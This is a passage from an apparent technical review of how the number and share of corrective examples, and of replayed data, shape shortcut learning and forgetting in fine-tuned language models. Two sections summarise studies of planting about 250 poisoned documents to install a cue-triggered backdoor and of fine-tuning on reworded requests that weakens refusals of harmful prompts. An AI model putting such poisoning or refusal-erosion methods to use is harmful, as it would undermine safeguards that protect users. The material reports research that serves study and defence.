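Pretraining can reduce the proportion of counterexamples a model needs. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, a linguistic rule (the main verb ends in "-ing") and a surface rule (the sentence contains "the") gave the same labels. They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

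| Words of pretraining | Share at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Change already under way at 0% |

On one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. Most of the weaker models could learn the linguistic features when the training labels were unambiguous, but they tended to adopt the surface rule when the labels fit both. Models needed far more pretraining to favour a linguistic feature than to represent it.

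Warstadt and colleagues describe a sharp change from one rule to the other and do not report an initial dip, but their main score would not show one. The score runs from −1 for consistent use of the surface rule to 1 for consistent use of the linguistic rule, and a model that gives every sentence the same label gets about 0. A shift from the surface rule to labelling every sentence positive would therefore look like progress. Their counterexamples were also of both types, which may have made that shift less likely.

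### Inoculation with a few hundred examples

The experiments so far mixed counterexamples into the training data. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) instead took a trained model that did badly on a challenge set (a test built to expose some weakness) and trained it further on a small number of examples from that set. They wanted to find out why the model did badly. If a few examples repair the weakness, the original training data probably lacked variety, but if they don't, the model itself may be inadequate.

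Most of their tests used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some challenge sets added an irrelevant phrase such as "and false is not true", because models had learned to associate "not" with contradiction. On two such sets, further training on 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the original training set, closed over 90% of the gap between the challenge and original scores of a model called ESIM, with little loss on the original test. Further training on misspelled sentences closed little of the gap, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual characters.

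On a third kind of challenge set, fine-tuning improved the models' scores but lowered their scores on the original test. ESIM closed the whole gap after fine-tuning on 100 numerical reasoning examples. Liu and colleagues found that about 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these had the label "neutral". Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. The corrective examples had probably taught the model a new shortcut rather than arithmetic, and this shortcut conflicted with the original task.

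A reading-comprehension test with a misleading sentence added to the end of each passage gave a similar result. After training on 400 of these passages, one model closed about 60% of its gap but lost 7% on the original test, probably because it learned to ignore the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for a larger RoBERTa model that judged statements about tables. Training on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved its challenge score but lowered its scores on the original tests. Developers should therefore retest the original task after even a small correction, and check whether the corrective examples share an accidental pattern.

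### When edited examples teach too narrow a rule

One way to write a counterexample is to change an existing example just enough to reverse its label. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. If a picture caption mentions two children eating pizza, "The two children are eating something" follows from it, and "The two children are drinking something" contradicts it. The unchanged words now appear once with each label, so the model should learn to ignore them.

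But some of the unchanged words matter. The number "two" also appears once with each label, although changing it to "three" would also reverse the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, formalised the problem with a linear model. The model learns to ignore the shortcut if the edits change all the features that determine the label. When the edits change only some of those features, the unedited ones lose their correlation with the label, and the model learns to ignore them too.

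Joshi and He derived a threshold for this under simplifying assumptions. They scaled the total signal in the useful features (the squared length of their mean vector) to 1. If the edited features carry less than

(1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

of that signal, a model trained on the edited data has a larger error than one trained without any edits. In this simplified setting, edits that cover half of what matters are worse than none.

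They found similar failures in real data. They trained one RoBERTa model on 700 inference examples and 700 copies that people had edited only by inserting words, and a baseline on 1,400 unedited examples. The edited data raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.3% on test edits that also inserted words, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replaced individual words and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits involving negation. A training set of the same size with several types of edits did better on a different inference dataset.

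The result was better for a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on 683 word-replacement edits, about 7% of the training examples, raised accuracy on the same type of edit from 65.8% to 77.4%. It also improved performance on several types of edit absent from training. So training on one type of edit can help with others, but this isn't guaranteed.

Writing more edits did not reliably solve the problem. For natural language inference, edited data beat unedited data of the same size only below about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He suggest that variety among the edits grew more slowly than their number. The edits could also strengthen an existing shortcut, the association between "not" and contradiction, because people often reversed a label by adding "not". On a test of that shortcut, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

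### Whether the pattern holds in later language models

Later experiments with language models support the link between dose and extractability, but they don't directly test for a dip at low doses. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for continuing a film review positively if the intended feature was present and negatively otherwise. As the intended feature became harder to extract, the share of shortcut-only prompts needed in training for a high reward on such prompts rose from 1% to 5% and then to 50%.

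The GPT-2 models still often failed on intended-only prompts. For the hardest feature, a high dose of counterexamples also worsened performance on prompts with both features. At a 50% dose, three quarters of the training prompts called for negative text, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write negatively regardless of the prompt.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested much larger models from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built nine datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained an artificial regularity. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with DPO and KTO, which also use rejected answers. Accuracy on five of the datasets, averaged over the three model sizes, shows the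 range of results when the share of examples with the regularity rises from 10% to 90%.

| Task | Regularity in the good answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Result always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Arithmetic | Certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Questions about a document | A certain keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
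| Questions about a document | Answer always in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document | Always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

If the unaffected examples in Shuieh and colleagues' experiments count as the corrective dose, cutting that dose from 90% to 10% often made little difference to accuracy, and one arithmetic result improved. One reason may be that some of the regularities in the affected examples don't prevent a correct answer. A model can add a needless keyword and still answer correctly, so accuracy doesn't measure whether it has learned the habit. Always replying "no answer" does prevent correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning lost most of its accuracy in that case. The experiments tested only two doses and measured overall accuracy, so they can neither confirm nor rule out a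 dip at a dose of around 1%.

Murray and colleagues tested more doses on a harmless habit of the language model Tülu 3, which often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". They traced the habit to the model's training data and varied the number of examples with and without the phrase. How often the model used the phrase depended on the mixture, and it never used it when the fine-tuning data lacked it. They conclude that the model learns a probability of using the phrase, which suggests that its behaviour changes gradually with the mixture rather than switching from one rule to another.

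Such a response is what one would expect of an ideal statistical learner. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula for a model that reproduces the probabilities in its training data. A shortcut shifts the log-odds of a positive answer by

log (share of positive examples with the shortcut / share of negative examples with the shortcut).

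If the word "refund" appears in 99% of complaints and 1% of other messages, seeing it shifts the log-odds of a complaint by about 4.6, enough to raise the probability from 50% to 99%. If counterexamples change those shares to 90% and 10%, the shift falls to 2.2, which raises the probability from 50% to only 90%. When the shares are equal, the shift is zero. In this formula the shortcut weakens steadily as counterexamples are added, so the dip that Jha and colleagues found probably comes from how their networks learned.

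Balanced data isn't always best, although Matton and colleagues use fine-tuning on it as their gold standard. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. With two layers and two attention heads, none of 30 networks learned the intended rule perfectly when half the examples were counterexamples. At a 30% share, 13 did, and at 10%, 23 did. With one layer and one head, larger shares worked better, and 10 networks succeeded at 50%, two at 30% and none at 10%.

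Chou and Hoang propose that a strong shortcut can help a sufficiently capable network. Once the shortcut handles 90% of the examples, those examples have almost no loss and hardly change the parameters. The remaining 10% then dominate the gradient and push the network towards a rule that also fits them. The measured gradients fit this account, though the experiments don't prove that it causes the improvement. The success can also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large parameters, 21 of the 30 two-layer networks found the intended rule when counterexamples made up 10% of the data, but 15 of them later lost it.

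## Whether the number or the share of examples matters

With counterexamples at a 1% share, the agents in Cheese in the Corner saw roughly 15,600 of them and still learned the wrong goal. According to the tolerance argument, this happened because the mistake reduced average performance only slightly. But an equally simple argument leads to the opposite conclusion, that a handful of corrective examples is enough no matter how much main data surrounds them.

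### Counting the evidence

Suppose a learner compares two rules by how well they predict its training data. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after training = odds before training × product of the likelihood ratios,

where the likelihood ratio of an example is its probability under the intended rule divided by its probability under the shortcut. A main example that fits both rules equally well has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where they were. So do ten million such examples. Only the corrective examples change the odds.

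As an illustration, let the learner start out favouring the shortcut by a million to one, and let each corrective example be nine times as probable under the intended rule. Six examples multiply the odds by 9⁶ = 531,441, which is not quite enough. Seven multiply them by 4,782,969, which puts the intended rule ahead by nearly five to one. In general, the odds become even at

*n* = ln(initial odds against the intended rule) / ln(likelihood ratio),

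and the size of the main data appears nowhere. Even the initial odds matter little, since a trillion to one raises the requirement only to 13 examples. The strength of each example matters more. With a ratio of 1.1 instead of 9, the original million to one takes 145.

The tolerance argument starts from much the same sum but divides it by the number of training examples. Seven examples leave the shortcut behind by a total of 7 × ln 9 ≈ 15.4 units of log-probability. That averages about 0.015 per example over 1,000 training examples, and 0.000015 over a million. A learner that compares totals abandons the shortcut in both cases. A training run that may stop 0.001 short of the best average loss has to abandon it only in the first. The two arguments therefore differ on whether training behaves more like adding or averaging.

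### Three ways the count can fail

Evidence counting assumes that the learner makes full use of every example. Gradient descent takes a finite number of small steps, so training may end before seven examples have had their full effect.

It also assumes that the main data are neutral. If each main example instead favours the shortcut very slightly, by a factor of 1.001 on average, the number of corrective examples needed is 11 for 10,000 main examples, 52 for 100,000 and 462 for a million. Between the last two sizes, the number needed grows almost in proportion to the main data, so the requirement is closer to a fixed share, about 0.05% at a million examples, than to a fixed count. In the retailer's data, a few dialogues in which staff wrongly hand over another customer's address could cause this slight bias.

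Finally, there may be more than two rules. For example, the shortcut might start with a weight of 1,000,000, the old rule with an exception with 100, and the intended rule with 1. If the exception covers all seven corrective examples, the weights afterwards are about 0.2, 100 and 1. The shortcut now has the least weight, but the old rule with an exception still outweighs the intended rule by 100 to 1, and more examples of the same kind will never change that ratio.

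### About 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues found the clearest case of a fixed number of examples being enough even as the training set grew. They were studying attacks that slip harmful documents into a training set, and they taught models a rare behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

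Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the results were similar. That is only a fourfold range, but in their fine-tuning experiments they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success again depended mainly on the number of rare examples. The formula they fitted to their results for Llama 3.1 8B implies that a hundredfold increase in the data raises the number of rare examples needed for 80% success by only about a tenth.

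Other findings in the same work fit less well with pure evidence counting. When individual batches contained a high density of the rare examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps that include such examples, and packing the examples into fewer batches provides fewer of these steps. If so, dilution partly offsets its own effect, because random mixing spreads the same examples over more steps. A lower learning rate also raised the number needed. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the model had learned the behaviour removed almost all of it, whereas under ideal evidence counting the order of the examples would make no difference.

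These models learned an exception. They behaved normally without the cue, and mostly did so even when the prompt contained a similar cue. An attacker wants that, but a developer who adds corrective examples usually wants the behaviour to generalise to other prompts. The experiment gives no reason to expect that 250 examples would be enough for that.

### Shares within a fixed thousand

An experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* appears to show that the share of examples matters. The researchers reworded harmless requests so that a safety-trained model tended to refuse them, and paired them with ordinary helpful answers. Fine-tuning on these pairs also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They then varied the share of reworded requests in a set of 1,000 examples and filled the rest with ordinary harmless examples. Low shares had weak or unstable effects, and most of the increase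 in the effect came above 70%.

Because the total was fixed, the count and the share rose together. A companion experiment helps to separate them by keeping 1,000 reworded examples and adding up to 2,000 others, either dialogue summaries or school maths problems. The table shows how many harmful test requests the model answered without a refusal phrase.

| Share of reworded examples | Fixed total of 1,000 | 1,000 reworded, plus summaries | 1,000 reworded, plus maths |
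|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 90% | 72% | – | – |
| 67–70% | 30% | 79% | 86% |
| 50% | 15% | 86% | 81% |
| 40% | – | 95% | 95% |
| 30–33% | 15% | 96% | 56% |
| 10% | 11% | – | – |

At a share of 50%, the model answered 15% of the harmful requests when the total was fixed and more than 80% when summaries and maths problems were added. So the share of the whole mixture doesn't determine the result. The number of reworded examples could explain the gap, since it was 500 in the first design and 1,000 in the second. But the other data also differed, coming from the same collection of general instructions as the reworded examples in the first design and from different tasks in the second. Perhaps the result depends on the share among similar prompts. Adding other tasks did make the answers less harmful on average, even where refusals stayed rare.

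### Competition on the same prompts

These results suggest that each view may hold under different conditions. The effect of the rare examples might depend on their number when they have a context of their own, and on their share when the main data gives different responses to the same prompts.

The second half follows from the way language models train. Suppose a fraction *p* of the examples answer a kind of prompt one way and the rest answer it another way, with nothing in the prompt to tell them apart. A model that gives the first answer with probability *q* has an expected loss of

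−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = *p*. The best policy is to reproduce the proportions, and enlarging both groups equally does not change it.

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested this prediction by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with answers written either as numerals ("12") or as words ("twelve"). With equal amounts of each, 45.3% of the model's correct answers were in words, against a prediction of 50%. With twice as much numeral data as word data, 31.2% were in words, against a prediction of 33.3%.

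The model still needed a minimum number of examples. In an early version of another of Chen's experiments, one convention added 1 to every answer. After one epoch with 238 examples of each convention, the model gave the altered answer only about 2% of the time, because its earlier training still outweighed the new examples. With more examples and three epochs, it learned both conventions. The order of the examples also mattered. About 41% of correct answers followed the altered convention when Chen mixed the two, compared with 87% when the altered examples all came last.

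Chen then marked the convention in the prompt, so each convention had its own context. The effect of order disappeared, and the model reached 87.5% of the best score it could have achieved with both conventions. This supports the reconciliation only indirectly, because the test with markers varied the order of the examples rather than their proportions.

Another test kept the number of correct examples constant. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each had one correct solution and one, two or four solutions with random errors. As the number of wrong solutions rose, the probability of the correct solution, relative to all the wrong ones the error generator could produce, fell from 56% to 45% to 36%. A model that copied the frequencies would have given 50%, 33% and 20%. The share mattered,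 but the random errors had less influence than their frequency would suggest. Training length was also fixed, so the models saw each correct solution less often when there were more wrong ones.

Errors that consistently followed one false rule had more influence. Krestnikov's model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when these errors made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%.

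General damage also seems to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying fractions of models' pretraining text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. For a smooth loss near its minimum, their theory predicts a power of 2, so halving that fraction would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured powers were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. But each comparison used a fixed amount of text, so the amount of corrupted text rose with its share.

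### Changing the number and the share separately

Clarke and colleagues separate number from share most directly. They studied habits tied to one feature of the prompt, such as answering one named user in German. They kept 5,000 examples associated with the habit and added up to 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the feature. This cut the share from 100% to under 5%, yet the habit rose from 0% to 72% of responses to prompts with the feature. When they fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the habit was most common at a share of 30% and absent at 0% and 100%.

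The number of rare examples also mattered. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 rare ones to learn the habit. The same share could produce a strong habit in a large dataset and none in a small one. At very low shares, adding clean data weakened the habit again once the average batch contained less than one rare example.

Clarke and colleagues explain the benefit of clean data with a regression model. If every example has both the feature and the task, nothing shows which of them goes with the habit. Clean examples have the task without the habit, so they point to the feature. In the model, the strength of the habit on a scale from 0 to 1 is

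*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*)),

where *n* is the number of rare examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the two kinds of task match. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to change. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 rare examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while completely unrelated ones leave it at 0.03. With only 500 rare examples, no amount of clean data can raise it above 0.25.

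Their results broadly agree with the formula. When they replaced all the clean examples in the German experiment with general instructions, the habit disappeared. It also disappeared when they removed the distinguishing feature. But the formula doesn't explain why one of their models learned the habit without clean data once it had about 50,000 of the rare examples.

So main data similar to the rare examples can do more than dilute them. It can also be evidence for a rule with an exception, because it rules out the simpler rule that the new behaviour applies to the whole task. This may also explain the safety-offset results. The simple reconciliation doesn't cover them, because the ordinary and reworded instructions both had helpful answers and so didn't contradict each other. But the ordinary instructions may have shown the model that only the oddly worded requests called for a change, which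 would have kept the change from spreading to harmful requests. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### When a separate context is not enough

The mazes are a clear exception. The agent could see when the cheese was away from the corner, and it was not penalised for going to the cheese in ordinary levels. Under the reconciliation, thousands of counterexamples should have been enough, but their share still mattered. Preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, may be another exception. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which conditional examples did not produce a general effect when they made up less than about 5% of the preference data, even though they had their own cue.

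Limited capacity can also make the share matter without any conflict. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) analyses models trained on a mixture of web text and a dataset dense with facts. A model with limited capacity minimises its average loss by using each unit of capacity where it lowers that average most. Suppose one unit could lower the loss on the factual data by 0.5 or the loss on web text by 0.01. If the factual data make up 1% of the mixture, the average gains are 0.005 and 0.0099, so web text is the better use. At 3%, the gains are 0.015 and 0.0097, so the factual data are the better use. The switch in this example comes at about 2%. The paper proves that such thresholds exist and finds that the critical share depends on model size. A single conditional behaviour probably takes up far less capacity than a large collection of facts, which could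 be why Souly and colleagues saw no such threshold.

A developer can find out which case applies by keeping the corrective examples fixed and adding to the main data, once with more prompts of the same kind and once with unrelated ones. The batch size and the number of passes through the corrective examples should stay the same.

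## How much replay prevents forgetting

Researchers have measured the effect of quantity more precisely for replay than for most other corrective examples. With a share *p* of replay, training minimises the weighted sum described earlier, (1 − *p*) × (fine-tuning loss) + *p* × (pretraining loss). If *p* is zero, a change that improves predictions on the new text lowers this sum even if it ruins predictions on the old text. With replay, such a change also raises the second term. This penalty is small at first, because a pretrained model is already close to the lowest pretraining loss it can reach, and small changes around that point raise the loss only slightly. The penalty grows as the model moves further away. Replay therefore mainly limits changes that do damage, which is some reason to expect a small share to work.

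### A law fitted to 1,500 runs

Bethune and colleagues pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including arXiv papers, emails, computer code and Wikipedia. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and set the replay share to 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5%. In each run they took the model at the point where its loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest, before it began to memorise the training text. For each domain they fitted this equation:

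*L* = *L*₀ + *A* × *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*) × *N*)^α + *E*

- *L* is the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, and *L*₀ is the loss before it, so *L* − *L*₀ is the forgetting.
- *D* is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens.
- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *p* is the share of replay, between 0 and 1.
- *B* measures how strongly replay protects the model in that domain.
- *A*, α and β set the size of the middle term and how fast it changes with *N* and *D*.
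- *E* is a floor that remains whatever the dose.

With more new text, the model trains longer before reaching its best point, so it drifts further. Larger models forget less. In the equation, replay has the same effect as enlarging the model. For arXiv papers *B* is 544, so at a 1% replay share 1 + *Bp* is 6.44, and the middle term is as small as it would be for a model with 6.44 times as many parameters and no replay. The fitted equations' predictions differed from the measured losses by about 0.5% on average.

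The table shows the middle term for the smallest model, fine-tuned on 30 million tokens, as calculated from the fitted constants. The figures in brackets are the reductions from replay.

| Replay share | arXiv papers | DM Mathematics (school-style problems) | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 0.45 (1.4-fold) | 0.32 (5.6-fold) | 0.11 (1.1-fold) |
| 0.5% | 0.23 (2.6-fold) | 0.10 (17-fold) | 0.08 (1.6-fold) |
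| 1% | 0.16 (4-fold) | 0.06 (28-fold) | 0.06 (2-fold) |
| 5% | 0.05 (12-fold) | 0.02 (93-fold) | 0.03 (4-fold) |

Mathematics problems look least like web text. Fine-tuning on them causes the most forgetting, and replay helps most there (*B* is 9,135, compared with 287 for Wikipedia).

The returns from replay diminish quickly. On arXiv papers, the first 1% of replay lowers the loss by 0.46, and the next four percentage points lower it by another 0.10. Once *Bp* is well above 1, the middle term falls roughly as *p*^−α, so when α is 0.74, each doubling of the replay share cuts the term by about 40%. A second fourfold reduction would require a replay share of about 7.4%, which is more than Bethune and colleagues tested.

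The floor *E* is between 0.05 and 0.06 in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change. They had lowered the rate gradually at the end of pretraining, and raising it again for fine-tuning undid some of the benefit, even when the training text was all pretraining data. For the smallest model on arXiv papers, the total rise in loss is 0.68 without replay and 0.22 with 1% replay. This means the model gives the correct next token about half its earlier probability without replay, and about four fifths with 1%. For the largest model, the middle term is only 0.05 without replay, so 1% replay reduces the total rise from 0.11 to 0.07.

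### A share that grows with the data

Bethune and colleagues offer 1% as a rule of thumb, but their equation implies that the share needed rises with the amount of new text. Suppose a developer uses 1% replay with some quantity of arXiv papers and then collects ten times as many. If the share stays at 1%, the middle term of the equation doubles. Bringing it back down takes a share of about 2.8%. The amount of replay therefore has to grow faster than the main data.

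The replay text also has to be varied enough. In most of their runs, Bethune and colleagues drew fresh pretraining text throughout, which took only about 600,000 tokens in one run with 1% replay. For their smallest model, they also tried limiting the supply to between 32,000 and 3.2 million distinct tokens. When the fine-tuning set was small, training ended early and a tiny supply was enough. With a large set, the model repeated the same replay text many times and began to memorise it, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

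### What average loss leaves out

The 1% rule concerns average loss on web text, in models that had not been trained for conversation. A help-desk model could predict web text about as well as it did before fine-tuning and still give a two-sentence answer to every request for an essay.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found this kind of damage after fine-tuning three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question–answer pairs from either biomedical articles or engineering documents. The models lost an average of 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored by the probability of each option, but 35 points on four tests that require a written answer. One of the models, SmolLM3-3B, fell from 71% to 9% on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions about its form. When asked for a letter to a friend, all in lower case, the fine-tuned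 model wrote one sentence with a capital letter. Its training answers were about 30 tokens long, and it had learned to give short answers to every prompt.

Standard written tests can miss changes too. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) describe an 80-billion-parameter model that, after training on legal data, improved slightly on a knowledge test and IFEval but fell 16.4% on a measure of how well its abilities hold up in other languages. They also found that changing the training data to limit forgetting had mixed effects across abilities.

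Forgetting can also include the loss of refusals, and protecting those with safety data raises separate questions about dose.

### Larger models and larger shares

Results for bigger models come mostly from continued pretraining, where developers train on billions of tokens of new text. Thede, Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 35 billion parameters on German or legal text in *Replay on Demand* (2026). Each run used about 12 billion tokens, 400 times the largest fine-tuning set in Bethune and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how much three models forgot when they learned German, without replay and with a 32% replay share.

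| Model | Rise in loss on general text | Drop on general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.419 → 0.019 | 10.8 → 3.9 points |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.437 → 0.130 | 5.0 → 2.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.483 → 0.027 | 9.1 → 4.4 points |

Replay removed 94% or more of the rise in loss in the two Qwen models but only half to two thirds of the drop in task scores. Part of the gap may come from the replay text, because the researchers used Nemotron's pretraining data in place of Qwen's, which are not public. But Nemotron-30B also had a gap in the same direction, though a smaller one, which is a further reason not to treat recovered loss as recovered ability. Replay did little harm to learning, as the loss on German text was slightly higher with replay in two of the models and lower in the third.

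The lowest fixed share in these experiments was 10%, so they don't test the 1% rule at this scale. Even 10% was not always enough to prevent forgetting. A 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on legal text with 10% replay still lost 6.7 points on general tasks. Earlier work on continued pretraining also used large shares. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 25% and 50% replay, which lowered a 99-million-parameter model's average loss from 3.23 to 2.86 and 2.65, respectively.

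A small share of replay can protect a specific skill during ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examines reasoning models trained many times on the same worked solutions. Further fine-tuning lowered such a model's score by 13.1 points more than a comparison model's. When 6.25% of each batch came from the model's own earlier training texts, the extra loss was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This replay did not reduce a 9-billion-parameter model's performance on the new task, but it did reduce learning in a separate test with a synthetic skill.

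### Choosing what to replay

A fixed share spends replay on text the model still predicts well. Thede, Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method that resembles selecting maze levels by regret. It works as follows:

1. The program draws twice as many texts as it needs for a batch, half of them new and half old.
2. It scores each old text by how much its loss has risen since training began.
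3. It scores each new text by how much higher its loss is than that of a reference model already trained on the new domain.
4. It trains on the half of the texts with the highest scores, whatever their source.

At the start, the model has forgotten nothing, so every old text scores zero and the batches are almost entirely new text. The replay share rises as the model forgets, reaching 19 to 32% by the end of training. In the German run with the 12-billion-parameter model, the most easily forgotten categories appeared up to 2.1 times as often as expected from their share of the replay text. On legal text, loss rose 43% less with this method than with a fixed 10% replay share, for the same progress on the new domain.

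The better result seems to depend on letting the replay share change during training as well as on picking useful texts. When the researchers selected texts by score but fixed the share at the same average, the model forgot more and learned less. They ran each condition only once, so small differences between runs are weak evidence.

### Replay that improves the new task

Replay can improve learning of the new task when the fine-tuning set is small, even though it takes training steps away from that task or adds to their number. Bethune and colleagues found that as the replay share *p* rose, the loss on new text often fell slightly and then rose again. They found that the model memorised the few new examples when there was too little replay, while too much made learning the new domain compete with keeping the old one. The effect was small enough that they left *p* out of their equation for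 the new task's loss.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found larger gains. They trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. They varied the replay share in the second stage and kept the total training length constant by shortening the first stage. They calculated that, to match the loss achieved with the best replay share for each domain, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much new data for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Code, the domain least like the web text, tolerated the least replay.

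The benefit depended on how rare the new material was in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the code into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. They suggest that replay helps when the material is rare because it slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning and keeps the model from fitting the noise in a small sample.

The same effect appeared in models with 8 billion parameters. Mixing general instruction data into demonstrations of web navigation raised accuracy from 32.9% by up to 4.5 points, more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. Replay also raised accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2 points. Many replay proportions worked about equally well for Basque, so a developer would not have to search long for a good one. However, replay does not make up for leaving a domain out of pretraining. *The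 Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that including domain data from the start still brought an advantage at every replay setting tested.

### Spare capacity and the learning rate

Replay can only preserve old knowledge if the model has room for both old and new. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6-million-parameter models pretrained mostly on English and then trained on Spanish. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. With replay, the first improved its Spanish without losing any English. The second had little capacity left, and it lost some English with every gain in Spanish. When the researchers weighted replay heavily enough to protect the English, models like the second failed to reach the target for Spanish.

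No amount of replay solves that problem, which may matter in practice because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter so that they cost less to run. But models with spare capacity forgot very little when Marek and colleagues added replay, and replay affected forgetting more than model size did.

The learning rate also affects how much forgetting replay has to prevent. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B without replay at many combinations of learning rate and batch size, then scored each model on the new task and nine older abilities. On tool use, reducing both the learning rate and the batch size lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the older abilities. On chemistry questions, the settings with the best new-task score gained only 2.2 points over a more cautious choice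 and lost 7.1 more points on the older abilities. A developer who looks only at the new task would choose the more damaging settings, and neither the training loss nor the distance the parameters had moved indicated the damage.

Caution was not enough for every task. On questions from the American bar exam, the best compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. Limiting the loss to 2 points reduced the gain to 7.3. Replay can help most on tasks like this one. The main patterns held for a 14-billion-parameter model.

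Training at a low learning rate also takes longer. Marek and colleagues found that once the rate was low, halving it doubled the steps needed to reach the same loss on the new text and did not reduce forgetting further. With replay, their models could train at a high rate and reach that loss sooner without the usual forgetting. The amount of replay needed therefore depends on the learning rate. Bethune and colleagues always set the rate to a thirtieth of its pretraining peak, so their 1% replay may be too little for a developer who trains at a higher rate.

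### Replay text written by the model

When the original data are unavailable, a frozen copy of the model can write the replay text, because a language model's output resembles its training text. There are two ways to train on it. Ordinary training raises the probability of each word in the saved text. Alternatively, the developer can compare the full list of next-word probabilities from the frozen copy with the list from the model in training, and penalise the difference:

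sum over all words *v* of *p*₀(*v*) × log(*p*₀(*v*) / *p*(*v*)),

where *p*₀ comes from the frozen copy and *p* from the model in training. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree. On text that the frozen copy wrote, both methods push the model the same way on average, but single sampled words make the push noisier.

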